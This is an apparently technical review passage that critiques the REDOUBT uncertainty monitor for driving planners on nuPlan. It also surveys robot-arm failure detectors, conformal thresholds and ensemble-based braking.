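The sign of the confidence term is a more serious puzzle. Adding confidence to the familiarity score makes sense, because high likelihood and high confidence both suggest a familiar scene. But adding it to the risk score makes a confident decision look *more* dangerous. With an estimated risk of 0.2 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the printed formula gives 0.55 when the normalized confidence $E_p$ is 0.9, but only 0.15 when it is 0.1. Replacing $E_p$ with $1 - E_p$ would give the expected result, a lower risk score for the more confident decision.

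Sign errors are easy to make with energy scores. Liu and colleagues' energy score is low for familiar inputs, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) uses the same convention. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives the same formula but says that unfamiliar inputs usually have the lower energy. $E_p$ lacks the usual minus sign, so it runs in the opposite direction to Liu and colleagues' score.

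The most likely explanation is that the program behind *REDOUBT* reverses the sign in the risk score and the printed formula does not show it. Including $E_p$ improved the detection of violations in the experiments, which would be surprising if higher confidence raised the risk score. Confident decisions may also have been riskier in those tests, in which case the printed sign would be right and the interpretation wrong. The code would settle the question, and anyone reusing the method should check it first.

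Even with the sign corrected, the design itself would have a problem, because the same confidence would make the scene look more familiar and the decision look less risky. Suppose that, for an unprotected turn, the normalized familiarity is 0.2, the estimated risk is 0.5 and the planner's confidence is 0.95. The car raises an alarm if familiarity is below 0.5 or risk is above 0.4, so both checks would raise an alarm without the confidence term. With $\lambda = 0.5$, familiarity rises to 0.58 and risk falls to 0.28, so the turn passes both checks. With $\lambda = 0.8$, familiarity is 0.35 and risk is 0.41, so both checks raise an alarm again.

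These numbers are invented, and a designer would choose the limits after combining the scores. But whatever the limits, a more confident planner passes both checks more easily, so overconfidence can weaken both.

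## The nuPlan test of checking both the scene and the decision

Wang and colleagues tested *REDOUBT*'s input check and risk estimate on nuPlan, first separately and then together. Separately, each did better than the planner's confidence, but the risk estimate raised a great many false alarms. The combined test produced the paper's main figure, a recall of 90.5%, which is much harder to interpret than the separate results.

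### How the test defines an unfamiliar scene

nuPlan labels its scenes with 73 scenario types, such as "starting left turn" and "changing lane". Wang and colleagues ranked the types by frequency. They treated the more common half, which accounts for 95% of the data, as familiar and the rarer half as unfamiliar. The planners trained on 300,000 scenes of familiar types only. The test set has 19,685 scenes of both kinds, with at most 500 of any one type.

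The four planners were PlanTF, PLUTO, GameFormer and PlanScope. Wang and colleagues call them diverse, but Jie Cheng co-wrote the papers on PlanTF, PLUTO and PlanScope, so agreement among the four planners is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated designs. Each planner drove in open loop, in closed loop with replayed traffic, and in closed loop with reactive traffic. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are averages over the four planners in reactive traffic.

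A rare label doesn't guarantee that a scene is new to the planner. Karnchanachari and colleagues assigned the labels with automatic searches for particular speeds, positions and movements. They made sure that the scenes each search found were of the intended type, but they cared less about finding every such scene. A recording with a common label such as "near multiple vehicles" could therefore also contain an unprotected turn. The unfamiliar scene in which a planned path left the road was of the type "traversing a pick-up or drop-off area". That type isn't especially unusual, since it is one of the 14 in nuPlan's official planning challenge.

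All the scenes also come from the same four cities, so the distribution shift is probably milder than a move to Munich would be. The milder shift may make unfamiliar scenes harder to detect, but it also means that the test can't show how well *REDOUBT* would work in a new place.

The unprotected turn may be especially hard to recognise in this dataset. nuPlan infers the state of traffic lights from how traffic moves and stores a state for each path through a junction. The main sign of an unprotected turn would be a green light for both the turning car and the oncoming cars. But only 68.7% of the inferred states were right when Karnchanachari and colleagues compared them with about 1,000 frames they had labelled by hand.

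### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

The table compares *REDOUBT*'s input check with seven others. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar scenes that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar scenes pass.

| Check | What it uses | AUROC | Unfamiliar scenes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Planner's output | 58% | 86% |
| Largest softmax probability | Planner's output | 61% | 88% |
| Energy score | Planner's output | 65% | 80% |
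| Largest raw score | Planner's output | 67% | 80% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Encoder vector | 74% | 75% |
| Distance to nearest training vectors | Encoder vector | 76% | 74% |
| Mixture of bell curves | Encoder vector | 76% | 76% |
| *REDOUBT* | Encoder vector and output | 82% | 61% |

Every check on the encoder vector did better than every check on the output alone. Checking the largest softmax probability stopped only 12% of unfamiliar scenes, compared with the 5% expected from stopping scenes at random. This is good evidence that planners are often about as confident in unfamiliar scenes as in familiar ones. The test did not measure how the drives ended, so it doesn't show whether the planners' decisions in unfamiliar scenes were bad.

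*REDOUBT* still missed most unfamiliar scenes at this threshold. If 50 of 1,000 scenes were unfamiliar, the same share as in all of nuPlan, it would stop about 19 of them, along with 48 familiar ones. Checking the largest softmax probability instead would stop about 6 unfamiliar scenes, with the same number of false alarms.

*REDOUBT*'s lead varied by planner. Its AUROC was 10 points above the best alternative's for PlanTF, but only about 3 points above for each of the other three planners. Its average AUROC was slightly higher in the other modes, at 83% with replayed traffic and 85% in open loop.

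A few of the published figures for the other checks look like copying errors. For example, PLUTO's entropy results are identical to two decimal places in replayed and reactive traffic, even though the drives differ. The gap between *REDOUBT* and the output-only checks is too wide for such errors to matter much.

### Predicting collisions and road departures

To test the risk score, Wang and colleagues let the planners drive and recorded which drives ended in an at-fault collision or left the drivable area. They compared the risk score with the energy score, which reflects only the planner's confidence.

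| Violation | Traffic | AUROC, energy score | AUROC, *REDOUBT* | False alarms, energy score | False alarms, *REDOUBT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | Reactive | 66% | 76% | 83% | 58% |
| At-fault collision | Replayed | 60% | 73% | 83% | 63% |
| Road departure | Reactive | 67% | 79% | 74% | 53% |
| Road departure | Replayed | 60% | 78% | 80% | 54% |

The false-alarm columns give FPR95, the false-alarm rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of violations. *REDOUBT* improved on the energy score for every planner in both kinds of traffic. On average it detected road departures better than collisions, perhaps because road edges don't move, so its distance field describes them well.

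A false-alarm rate of 58% is very high in practice. If 2% of 1,000 scenes ended in an at-fault collision, *REDOUBT* would catch 19 of the 20 but also raise about 568 false alarms in the 980 clean drives. Only one alarm in 31 would precede a collision. A nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds, so 1,000 of them cover just over four hours of driving, with a false alarm every 26 seconds on average. The energy score would raise about 818 false alarms to catch the same 19 collisions.

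The 2% is an assumption, but it is reasonable for simulation. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for avoiding at-fault collisions in ordinary nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic. PLUTO scored 97.1 out of 100 and PlanTF scored 95.2, which corresponds to collisions in roughly 3% and 5% of drives. At 5%, about one alarm in 13 would precede a collision. The share would be far smaller on public roads.

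Engineers could set a stricter threshold and accept that the check will miss more collisions. Wang and colleagues don't report how many it would miss, but their figures set a limit. The AUROC equals the area under a curve that plots the share of collisions caught against the false-alarm rate. Let $t$ be the share caught when only 5% of clean drives trigger an alarm. Because a looser threshold never catches fewer collisions, the curve is at least $t$ between false-alarm rates of 5% and 58%, and at least 95% from there on. The area is 0.757, so

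$$0.53\,t + 0.42 \times 0.95 \le 0.757 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \le 0.68.$$

At a 5% false-alarm rate, *REDOUBT* would miss at least about a third of collisions, and probably many more, because this estimate uses the most favourable curve that fits the two figures.

### What the violation test leaves open

The violation results combine familiar and unfamiliar scenes, so they would not reveal whether the risk head works well only on the scene types it was trained on. Separate figures would show whether the head is reliable in unprotected turns, where it is most needed.

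The energy score is also the only baseline in this part of the test, and it is a weak one, since earlier work gave little reason to expect confidence to measure crash risk. Stronger baselines would include time to collision, disagreement within an ensemble, or the violation energy calculated directly from the planned path. Even the number of nearby cars would be a useful baseline, because a head that had learned only that crowded scenes are risky could also beat the energy score.

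Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) included this kind of control in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, a study of three camera-based planners. They hid parts of the camera images to find which parts a planner relied on for its path, then measured how concentrated that reliance was. These measures predicted, with an AUROC of about 77%, whether a planned path would run into a recorded obstacle. Predictions based on the number and arrangement of visible objects reached only 55% to 64%, so crowding explained little of the result.

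The 77% is not directly comparable with *REDOUBT*'s 76%, because Yang and colleagues used different data and tested the planners in open loop. Their method also takes 3 to 21 minutes per scene, far too long for a moving car. But their control would be easy to add to the nuPlan test.

The violation labels depend on nuPlan's rules about fault. Karnchanachari and colleagues penalise a planner for hitting stopped road users, road users in front of it, and road users in the next lane during a lane change. They don't penalise it when another vehicle hits it from behind or while it is standing still. Their description doesn't clearly cover an oncoming car hitting the side of a turning car, an obvious risk in an unprotected left turn. Some of the crashes that matter most here may therefore be labelled as drives without violations.

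The behaviour of simulated traffic also affects the score. When Jaeger and colleagues replayed the human drivers' paths, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions was 98.8 with replayed traffic but 85.6 with reactive traffic. This drop overstates the problem for planners, because they can respond when the simulated cars do something new, while a replayed human can't.

But planners' results also change with the traffic model. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-based cars with cars that learned to drive from data. On a set of hard scenes, this raised PlanTF's overall score from 60 to 73 and lowered the score of the rule-based PDM-Closed from 75 to 67. Some of the violations that *REDOUBT* had to predict may therefore have resulted from unrealistic traffic. *REDOUBT* beat the energy score by a similar margin in replayed traffic, which is reassuring because replayed traffic has different flaws.

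Wang and colleagues tested in open loop how well the head predicts the distance between the planned path and the human's, using the error measure from the *Shifts* dataset (lower is better). With PLUTO, *REDOUBT* scored 0.297, the best alternative 0.350 and a perfect ranking 0.277, so *REDOUBT* closed about 73% of the gap between the best alternative and a perfect ranking. It closed 71% for PlanScope, 44% for PlanTF and 35% for GameFormer. These results are good but cover only open-loop driving.

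### How much each component contributes

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of *REDOUBT* to see how much each one helped. Without the planner's confidence, the AUROC for collisions fell from 76% to 72% and the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 69%. For road departures, the AUROC fell by less than one point. So the planner's confidence contains useful information about collisions on average. But confident mistakes may be too few to affect the average, so we can learn little about them from this result.

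With replayed traffic, GameFormer's energy score detected collisions with an AUROC of 53%, barely better than guessing, and the risk head alone reached 63%. Combining the risk head with the planner's confidence raised the AUROC to 74%, which is puzzling. A nearly useless score can improve another this much if the two share errors that cancel out, but that would be unusual. The sign of the confidence term is uncertain, so this result is worth checking in the code.

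The components of the input check had uneven effects. Starting the flow from several bell curves instead of one raised the AUROC for unfamiliar scenes from 75% to 82% in reactive traffic, but only from 82.8% to 83.0% in replayed traffic. Converting time into waves added between one and two points. For PlanTF, the flow without the planner's confidence reached 80% in reactive traffic and 69% in replayed traffic. Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so readers can't tell how much of this variation is chance, and a gain of one or two points is weak evidence that a component helps.

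*REDOUBT* worked best when the weight $\lambda$ was between 0.5 and 0.8, so the flow or the risk head counted at least as much as the planner's confidence. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the weight for their main results. If they chose it on the test scenes, those results are slightly too favourable.

The checks are fast enough to run while driving. They added about 3 milliseconds for PlanTF, PLUTO and PlanScope and 11 for GameFormer, on a system that produces a new plan every 50 milliseconds. A car's computer may be slower than the server in the experiment, but the checks could take considerably longer and still be fast enough.

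### What the 90.5% recall measures

For the combined test, Wang and colleagues counted a case as potentially unsafe if the scene was unfamiliar or the drive ended in a violation. *REDOUBT* caught 90.5% of these cases in reactive traffic, compared with 55.3% and 65.7% for two existing methods.

*REDOUBT*'s recall of 90.5% means little without the number of false alarms, which Wang and colleagues don't report. An alarm that sounded at random in 90.5% of scenes would have the same recall on average. They also don't give the thresholds for raising an alarm. *REDOUBT*'s recall was between 90.0% and 91.3% for all four planners, while that of the other methods ranged from 50% to 73%. Such uniform results could mean that Wang and colleagues set the thresholds to reach about 90%. A system with two checks will also usually catch more than a system with one because it raises more alarms, so a fair comparison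 would hold the number of false alarms equal.

The 90.5% is the sum of three shares of all potentially unsafe cases.

| Cases caught | Share of all potentially unsafe cases |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scene, with a violation | 78.6% |
| Unfamiliar scene, no violation | 10.7% |
| Familiar scene, with a violation | 1.2% |
| Missed, kind not stated | 9.5% |

Even if every missed case was a familiar scene, unfamiliar scenes would make up 89% of the total. The recall therefore mostly measures how many unfamiliar scenes set off some alarm. It gives almost no information about violations in familiar scenes, such as the crash in the dense left turn, and an input check can't catch those. *REDOUBT* could have caught anywhere from 11% of the violations in familiar scenes, if they included all the missed cases, to 100%, if they included none.

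The shares are also hard to believe as they stand, because they imply that between 80% and 89% of drives in unfamiliar scenes ended in a violation, depending on which cases *REDOUBT* missed. Planners avoided at-fault collisions in 79% to 89% of drives in the new cities that Canevaro and colleagues used, which were probably a harder test.

Swapping the first two labels in the table would give a violation rate of 11% to 20%, which is far more plausible. Alternatively, "uncertain" may mean that the risk check raised an alarm, not that a violation occurred. That check had false-alarm rates above 50%, so it could easily have flagged most unfamiliar scenes. In either case, most of the "unsafe" cases might be drives in which nothing went wrong.

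The share for familiar scenes is also suspiciously small. If each common scenario type filled its quota of 500, the test set would have at least 18,000 familiar scenes and fewer than 1,700 unfamiliar ones. The published shares would then imply a violation rate of about 1% or less in familiar scenes, well below the collision rates that Jaeger and colleagues found for PlanTF and PLUTO. Some common types may have fallen short of their quotas, but Wang and colleagues don't give the number of scenes in each group.

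They also seem to have swapped the two existing methods. Their text attributes the 55.3% to estimating decision uncertainty and the 65.7% to detecting unfamiliar scenes. In their table, the 55.3% belongs to the mixture of bell curves, which they otherwise use to detect unfamiliar scenes, and the 65.7% belongs to the energy score, their only alternative for predicting violations.

### Should a clean drive in an unfamiliar scene count as unsafe?

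Wang and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar scene remains hazardous even if no violation follows immediately. For example, a planner that crashes in one of every ten unprotected turns will still complete a single simulated turn without crashing 90% of the time. One clean drive is therefore weak evidence that the decision was safe, and a check that refused to certify it may have been right.

But the same reasoning doesn't justify counting every unfamiliar scene as unsafe, because some rare scenario types may be easy. If 15% of drives in unfamiliar scenes end in a violation, a check that stops all of them interrupts 85 clean drives for every 15 bad ones, yet all 100 stops count as successes in the recall figure. Simulating each scene many times, with small changes in the traffic, would separate the risky scenes from the merely rare ones.

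The paper's only evidence on confident mistakes in unprotected turns is one illustrated scene. Wang and colleagues report no violation in it, and they don't give the planner's probability for the chosen path or the number of similar turns in the test set. The scene shows how an output-only check could fail, but not how often that happens.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that *REDOUBT* may flag more scenes than existing methods and that engineers would have to balance missed dangers against false alarms. They suggest using its scores as extra information for a car's existing safety systems, for instance to help decide when to ask a human to take over, or switching it on only in high-risk areas. They also want to test it on other datasets, since nuPlan was the only large one that offered both open-loop and closed-loop planning tests.

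No independent test of *REDOUBT* seems to have appeared yet. Yang and colleagues cite it to support the point that a dangerous scene does not always make a planner fail, but they did not run it. Wang and colleagues link to their code in the published version, so other researchers should be able to count the false alarms in familiar scenes and check how many drives in unfamiliar scenes ended in a violation.

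## Failure detectors trained only on successful runs

*REDOUBT* uses a rule, the violation energy, to label planned paths, so it doesn't need recorded crashes. Other detectors need neither crashes nor a rule. They learn what successful runs look like and raise an alarm when a run looks different. This approach works only if the runs that look unusual are also the ones that fail. Researchers have tested it mostly on robot arms, where a failure usually means a dropped object and little harm.

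### An early monitor for simulated cars

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) presented SelfOracle, a monitor for cars that steer by camera. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary driving rebuilds ordinary images well and strange ones badly, so the difference between the original and rebuilt images indicates how unfamiliar the view is.

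The researchers set the alarm threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve for positive numbers, to the errors from ordinary driving. In their example, the average error is 0.038, and an engineer who accepts false alarms on 1% of ordinary images would set the threshold at about 0.065.

Stocco and colleagues tested three steering networks on three simulated tracks in darkness, rain, snow and fog. They report that SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and road departures, up to six seconds ahead. With one steering network and a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, SelfOracle caught 149 of 196 impending failures in the unusual conditions but raised 304 false alarms. Its false-alarm rate was 4% in ordinary conditions and 13% in the unusual ones, where rain, for example, makes an image hard to rebuild even if the car can cope with it.

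### FAIL-Detect's score

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a failure detector for robot arms that learned by imitation. Its best-performing score resembles *REDOUBT*'s input check. A flow network learns to map observations from successful runs to a standard bell curve. The network then maps each new observation to a point $z_0$, and the score is that point's squared distance from the centre, $\lVert z_0\rVert^2$. For example, if the network halves every value, observations at 2 and 8 map to 1 and 4 and score 1 and 16.

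This score leaves out the integral that *REDOUBT* uses to account for how the flow spreads points apart, because that integral is hard to estimate in many dimensions. With a single input variable, the end point then depends only on the share of training values below the input, so recording a distance as a logarithm would not change the score. This avoids the dependence on units that Le Lan and Dinh found in density checks.

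But the score can miss an input that falls between two clusters. If successful runs form equal clusters around −3 and 3, half of all values lie below 0, so an input of 0 maps to the centre of the bell curve. It gets the lowest possible score, although hardly any successful run comes near it. Including the omitted integral would have shown that such an input is rare. Driving scenes plausibly form clusters too, so this weakness could matter for a planner.

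Xu and colleagues compared several scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed. Guessing would give 50%, while the best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These averages seem to use whichever score did best in each setting, so choosing a score in advance would probably give slightly worse results.

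### What a conformal threshold guarantees

FAIL-Detect sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a method that limits the false-alarm rate without assuming that scores follow a particular distribution. Suppose an engineer has 19 successful runs that were not used to train the score. The engineer records the highest score in each run and sets the threshold at the largest of these 19 values. If a new successful run is of the same kind, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm is at most one in 20, or 5%.

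A constant threshold suits many robot tasks badly because scores rise and fall during a run. A detector may find every grasp slightly unusual, for example, even when the grasp succeeds. Xu and colleagues therefore use a threshold that changes over time,

$$\eta_t = \mu_t + h_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at time $t$ and $h_t$ is a margin. They choose the margin so that, for a new successful run with scores $s_t$,

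$$P(s_t > \eta_t \text{ at any time } t) \le \alpha.$$

*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes another robot monitor, which bases the margin on each calibration run's largest deviation from the average. The paper calls the resulting false-alarm rate approximate because the calculation omits the correction for a finite number of runs.

The guarantee does not cover missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also requires exchangeability, meaning that the new run and the calibration runs could swap places without changing the probabilities. A run in an unfamiliar scene breaks this condition, so the guarantee does not hold in the scenes where a planner most needs a check.

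Xu and colleagues saw the effect on real robots. They calibrated the thresholds in familiar conditions, then ran the robots with a towel that started out crumpled or was a new colour. Most detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successful runs were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. They also tried calibrating on successful runs from the new setting, but a car making its first unprotected turn has no such runs to calibrate on.

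### Does checking both observations and actions help?

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tests FIPER, a method that checks both the input and the output of robot policies, outside driving. To detect unfamiliar observations, FIPER uses random network distillation, which compares the outputs of two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. The outputs differ more on unfamiliar observations because the second network wasn't trained on them.

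FIPER also samples many possible action sequences for the same observation and measures their entropy. Variance would be misleading because a robot may sensibly pass an obstacle on either side. Samples split between the two sides have high variance, but their entropy is fairly low if they form two clear groups. FIPER adds up each score over recent time steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

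The table shows balanced accuracy on three simulated tasks and two real ones (the rope and the chair).

| Task | Observations alone | Actions alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Stacking blocks | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 55% | 71% | 71% |
| Folding a rope | 72% | 82% | 85% |
| Pushing a chair | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Average | 67% | 74% | 78% |

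Combining the two checks worked better on average than using either alone, but about four-fifths of the gain over the action check came from the chair-pushing task. On the three simulated tasks, the combination was at most one point better than the action check alone, so these results give only modest support for using both.

FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its checks detect a problem, whereas in *REDOUBT* either check is enough. FIPER would therefore pass a confident decision in an unfamiliar scene, such as the unprotected turn.

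This mattered little for the robots. The most accurate version of FIPER, which required both signs, caught 91% of failures, with false alarms on 35% of successful runs. A version that accepted either sign caught 93%, with false alarms on 57%. So most failures showed both signs at some point in the run. But an arm that misses its grasp may keep trying, and its uncertainty may show only after the mistake. That would be too late for a car, which has to judge the gap before it enters the junction.

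The 35% also exceeds the rates of 1% to 10% that Römer and colleagues aimed for. Some of the successful runs took place in altered conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. The most accurate version uses a separate threshold for each moment of the run, and their proof does not cover thresholds of that type. They also calibrated the detector on only ten successful runs for each real task, which is too few to guarantee a rate below one in 11.

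In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) applied the either-or rule to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One check measures how unusual the model's internal features are, and the other measures how much each new plan contradicts the previous one. The researchers report that only the two checks together did well on nearly all of six real tasks.

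However, the pair often scored between its two parts on area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector catches most failures with few false alarms. When one model stacked blocks, the plan check scored 0.95, the feature check 0.73 and the pair 0.81. When another model handled a drawer, the plan check scored 0.83, the feature check 0.90 and the pair 0.91. Combining the checks mainly protects against relying on the wrong one for a particular task.

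An either-or rule seems the better choice for a car. Römer and colleagues also recommend considering it where failures could endanger people, despite the extra false alarms. Neither team tested a weighted sum of the two scores, which the theory of Franc and colleagues favours.

### Predicting simulated crashes from past motion

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, apply the approach to traffic. They split a vehicle's observed motion in half and train a network to predict the second half from the first. Both halves already lie in the past, so a car can check the prediction immediately. Their score is

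$$S = \lVert \nabla_h L \rVert,$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss and $h$ is the vector that enters the network's last layer. The score measures how strongly the loss would respond to a small change in the network's internal description of the motion.

For each of three tasks in a simple traffic simulator, De Vita and colleagues trained a planner by reinforcement learning and then trained the detector on 10,000 collision-free episodes. They tested it on 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision, taking the score one second before impact. The table gives AUROC. The comparison methods include an isolation forest, which flags data points that a few random splits can separate from the rest.

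| Detector | Merge | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 99.9% | 95.8% | 96.1% |
| Isolation forest | 99.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| Autoencoder | 99.9% | 85.1% | 64.3% |

The intersection result is impressive, but one second is a short warning. One second before impact, a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle is 15 metres away, and it needs 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If it started braking a fifth of a second late, it would hit the obstacle at about 6 metres per second. The vehicles may also be moving abnormally by the time of the warning, in which case the score is partly detecting a crash that has already begun.

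On the *Shifts* data, the gradient score separated familiar scenes from those in new cities or bad weather with an AUROC of 70.9%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method. An autoencoder's reconstruction error, the kind of measure SelfOracle used, did no better than guessing on these recorded paths. The test measured only how well the methods detected unfamiliar scenes, not whether forecasts or plans went wrong in them.

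In another experiment, close to the problem of the unprotected turn, De Vita and colleagues removed left turns from a prediction network's training data and then tried to detect them. They reported an AUROC of 70.3%. But in this group of experiments, unfamiliar motion often produced *smaller* gradients than familiar motion, which they attribute to unstable training after removing so much data. An AUROC above 50% may therefore depend on treating smaller gradients as the sign of unfamiliar motion, and nobody would know to do that without examples of the missing turns.

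### Harmless and dangerous novelty

In *Can you trust your Agent?* (2024), Haider, Roscher and colleagues tested whether detectors can tell dangerous novelty from harmless novelty. They trained a simulated robot arm with reinforcement learning to carry a box to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 ordinary runs. Then they made the box larger or 20 times heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the table's edge, or kept it moving. A run counted as dangerous if the object fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 centimetres onto the table. This happened in 12 of 100 runs with the box near the edge and in 68 of 100 with the moving box.

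Three detectors, trained on ordinary runs, separated altered conditions from ordinary ones with an average AUROC of about 90%. To test whether the alarms would have come in time, Haider and colleagues repeated each dangerous run and froze the arm earlier and earlier until the object no longer fell. Freezing the arm early enough would have prevented 151 of the 198 dangerous events.

The detectors did badly by this standard. Averaged over the five changes, they raised a timely alarm in 52% to 65% of the cases where one could have helped, but they also raised false alarms in 81% to 85% of the cases where there was nothing to prevent.

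One reason is that the heavy box looks normal until the arm tries to lift it, and the detectors gave timely warnings in only 10% to 43% of those cases. The large box looked strange from the start and set off alarms in almost every run, dangerous or not. The threshold added to the false alarms because it flagged 1% of individual time steps in ordinary runs, and each run has many steps. A conformal threshold for whole runs would reduce these chance alarms, but the heavy box would still look normal before the lift.

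### What outcome labels buy

Labelled failures could teach a detector which departures from successful runs matter. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels sparingly. Its network first trains only on successful demonstrations, learning to predict a random string of +1s and −1s for each example. For a pattern that occurs $n$ times, its best prediction is the average of the $n$ random strings. The expected square of each entry in that average is $1/n$, so a pattern seen once scores about 1 and a pattern seen 100 times scores about 0.01.

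Just two parameters, fitted to labelled successes and failures, then convert the score into a probability of success. In simulation, VLAConf ranked failed runs above successful ones with an AUROC of 87.6%. A linear predictor trained directly on the labels reached 73.1%, and another method trained only on successes reached 57.1%.

The conversion never changes which of two runs has the higher risk, so the labels did not affect the 87.6%. They did help produce a probability that a robot can use when deciding whether to ask for help. But Huang and colleagues refitted the two parameters with labelled runs for each new set of altered conditions, and developers cannot collect crash data in advance from every kind of unfamiliar junction.

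Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, uses labels to change the robot's own confidence. The method pairs moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task and trains the control model to be more confident in the successful one. If the two confidences are $c^+$ and $c^-$, the loss is

$$\left[\max(0,\; 0.2 - c^+ + c^-)\right]^2,$$

which reaches zero once the successful attempt leads by 0.2. Before this training, confidence predicted failure with an AUROC of 45%, slightly worse than guessing. Afterwards the same measure reached 73%.

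Because the training changes the controller, it can change how the robot acts. Average task success fell from 58% to 55%, although a drop this small could be chance. A simple linear detector that left the controller unchanged scored 64%. CalVLA scored higher, but the test was too small to establish that it was better. In the smaller validation set, the linear detector scored higher, with 70% to CalVLA's 63%. Most of the benefit may therefore be available without changing the controller.

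Training on labelled failures can also produce a detector that works mainly for the kinds of failure it has seen. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026), a detector trained on failures with a partly blocked camera image recognised the moments before such failures with an AUROC of 97%, but reached only 69% when the image was shaking instead. The detector also gave more than three warnings per run in normal conditions. Even the 97% overstates its performance, because training and testing used the same tasks and starting positions.

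Adding more varied labelled runs helps somewhat. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) included runs with clutter, new objects and reworded instructions, and detection improved in all four of their test settings. But for one model on a real robot, the F1 score (which balances missed failures against false alarms) rose only from 0.41 to 0.54, below the 0.73 that predicting failure every time would have scored.

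*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that failures can be costly and unsafe to collect and may still not cover the conditions a robot later meets. Godwin had 257 failures to work with from 500 simulated attempts, but a driving planner that collides in 3% of simulated drives would need about 8,600 drives to produce as many.

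### From robot arms to traffic

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a paper on monitoring driving models, groups SelfOracle with several robot-arm detectors as runtime monitors. The robot-arm methods can transfer to driving planners, since a planner also has an encoder and its simulated drives also succeed or fail. Their accuracy figures are much less likely to transfer.

Robot tasks have a typical order and length, so a threshold that changes over time makes sense for them. The tenth second of folding a towel, for example, resembles the tenth second of the previous attempt. Such a threshold may not suit driving, because two drives may have nothing in common at the tenth second. Seligmann and colleagues used a constant threshold because some of their robot runs varied greatly in length.

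Römer and colleagues found that detectors which add up scores over a whole run recognise robot failures mainly because failed runs last longer. A collision often cuts a drive short, so in driving, a run's length would no longer indicate failure or would even suggest success.

Failures are also far rarer in traffic. If FIPER matched its average detection and false-alarm rates in 1,000 simulated drives, 20 of which ended in a collision, it would catch about 18 collisions and raise 343 false alarms. A stationary arm is also usually safe, so a false alarm delays it only briefly, but a car that stops halfway through a left turn may cause a crash.

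Driving differs from robot manipulation most in that the danger often comes from someone else. A robot that drops a towel soon sees something that no successful run contains, but a car turning across traffic may follow a smooth and ordinary path until the oncoming car reaches it. A detector can catch this in time only if its description of success includes both the paths drivers take and the gaps they accept.

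Researchers could test this without collecting any crashes for training. Planners complete most simulated nuPlan drives without a violation, so successful runs are plentiful. Researchers could train detectors on those drives, test them on the same unfamiliar scenario types as in *REDOUBT*, and count violations in familiar and unfamiliar scenes separately.

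## Driving experiments in which doubt triggers a safer action

A detector can rank risky drives perfectly and still prevent no collisions, because the car also needs a safer action and enough time to carry it out. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs just over 6 metres to stop. If the alarm comes when the car is 5 metres from the path of oncoming traffic, the car will stop in that path.

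Since 2020, researchers have tried several responses to doubt, from braking to querying a remote model. Some tests ran in closed loop, while others only scored single plans, which is weaker evidence.

### Braking when ten networks disagree

Hoel tested the idea first on a highway and then at an intersection. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained a simulated truck on a three-lane, one-way road. Ten networks each estimate the value of every available action, meaning the total reward the truck can expect after taking it. For action $a$ in situation $s$, network $k$ outputs

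$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\,p_k(s,a),$$

where $f_k$ learns from experience, $p_k$ is a random network that never changes, and $\beta$ sets its weight. In familiar situations, training teaches each $f_k$ to compensate for its random partner, so the ten values agree. In unfamiliar situations nothing has taught it to do so, and the values tend to differ.

The doubt about an action is the standard deviation of its ten values divided by their average. The truck takes the action with the highest average value among those whose doubt is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it stays in its lane and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. Because each action has its own doubt score, the truck can reject a lane change without having to stop.

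In ordinary traffic, the doubt about the chosen action settled at around 0.01, so Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02. They then put a stationary vehicle in the truck's lane. No vehicle in training had a desired speed below 15 metres per second. An agent with a single network braked too late and hit the stationary vehicle. The ensemble also gave the highest average value to keeping its speed, but its doubt exceeded the threshold as soon as the vehicle came within sensor range, 200 metres away. Braking from 25 metres per second takes 78 metres, so this happened almost five seconds before the truck had to start braking.

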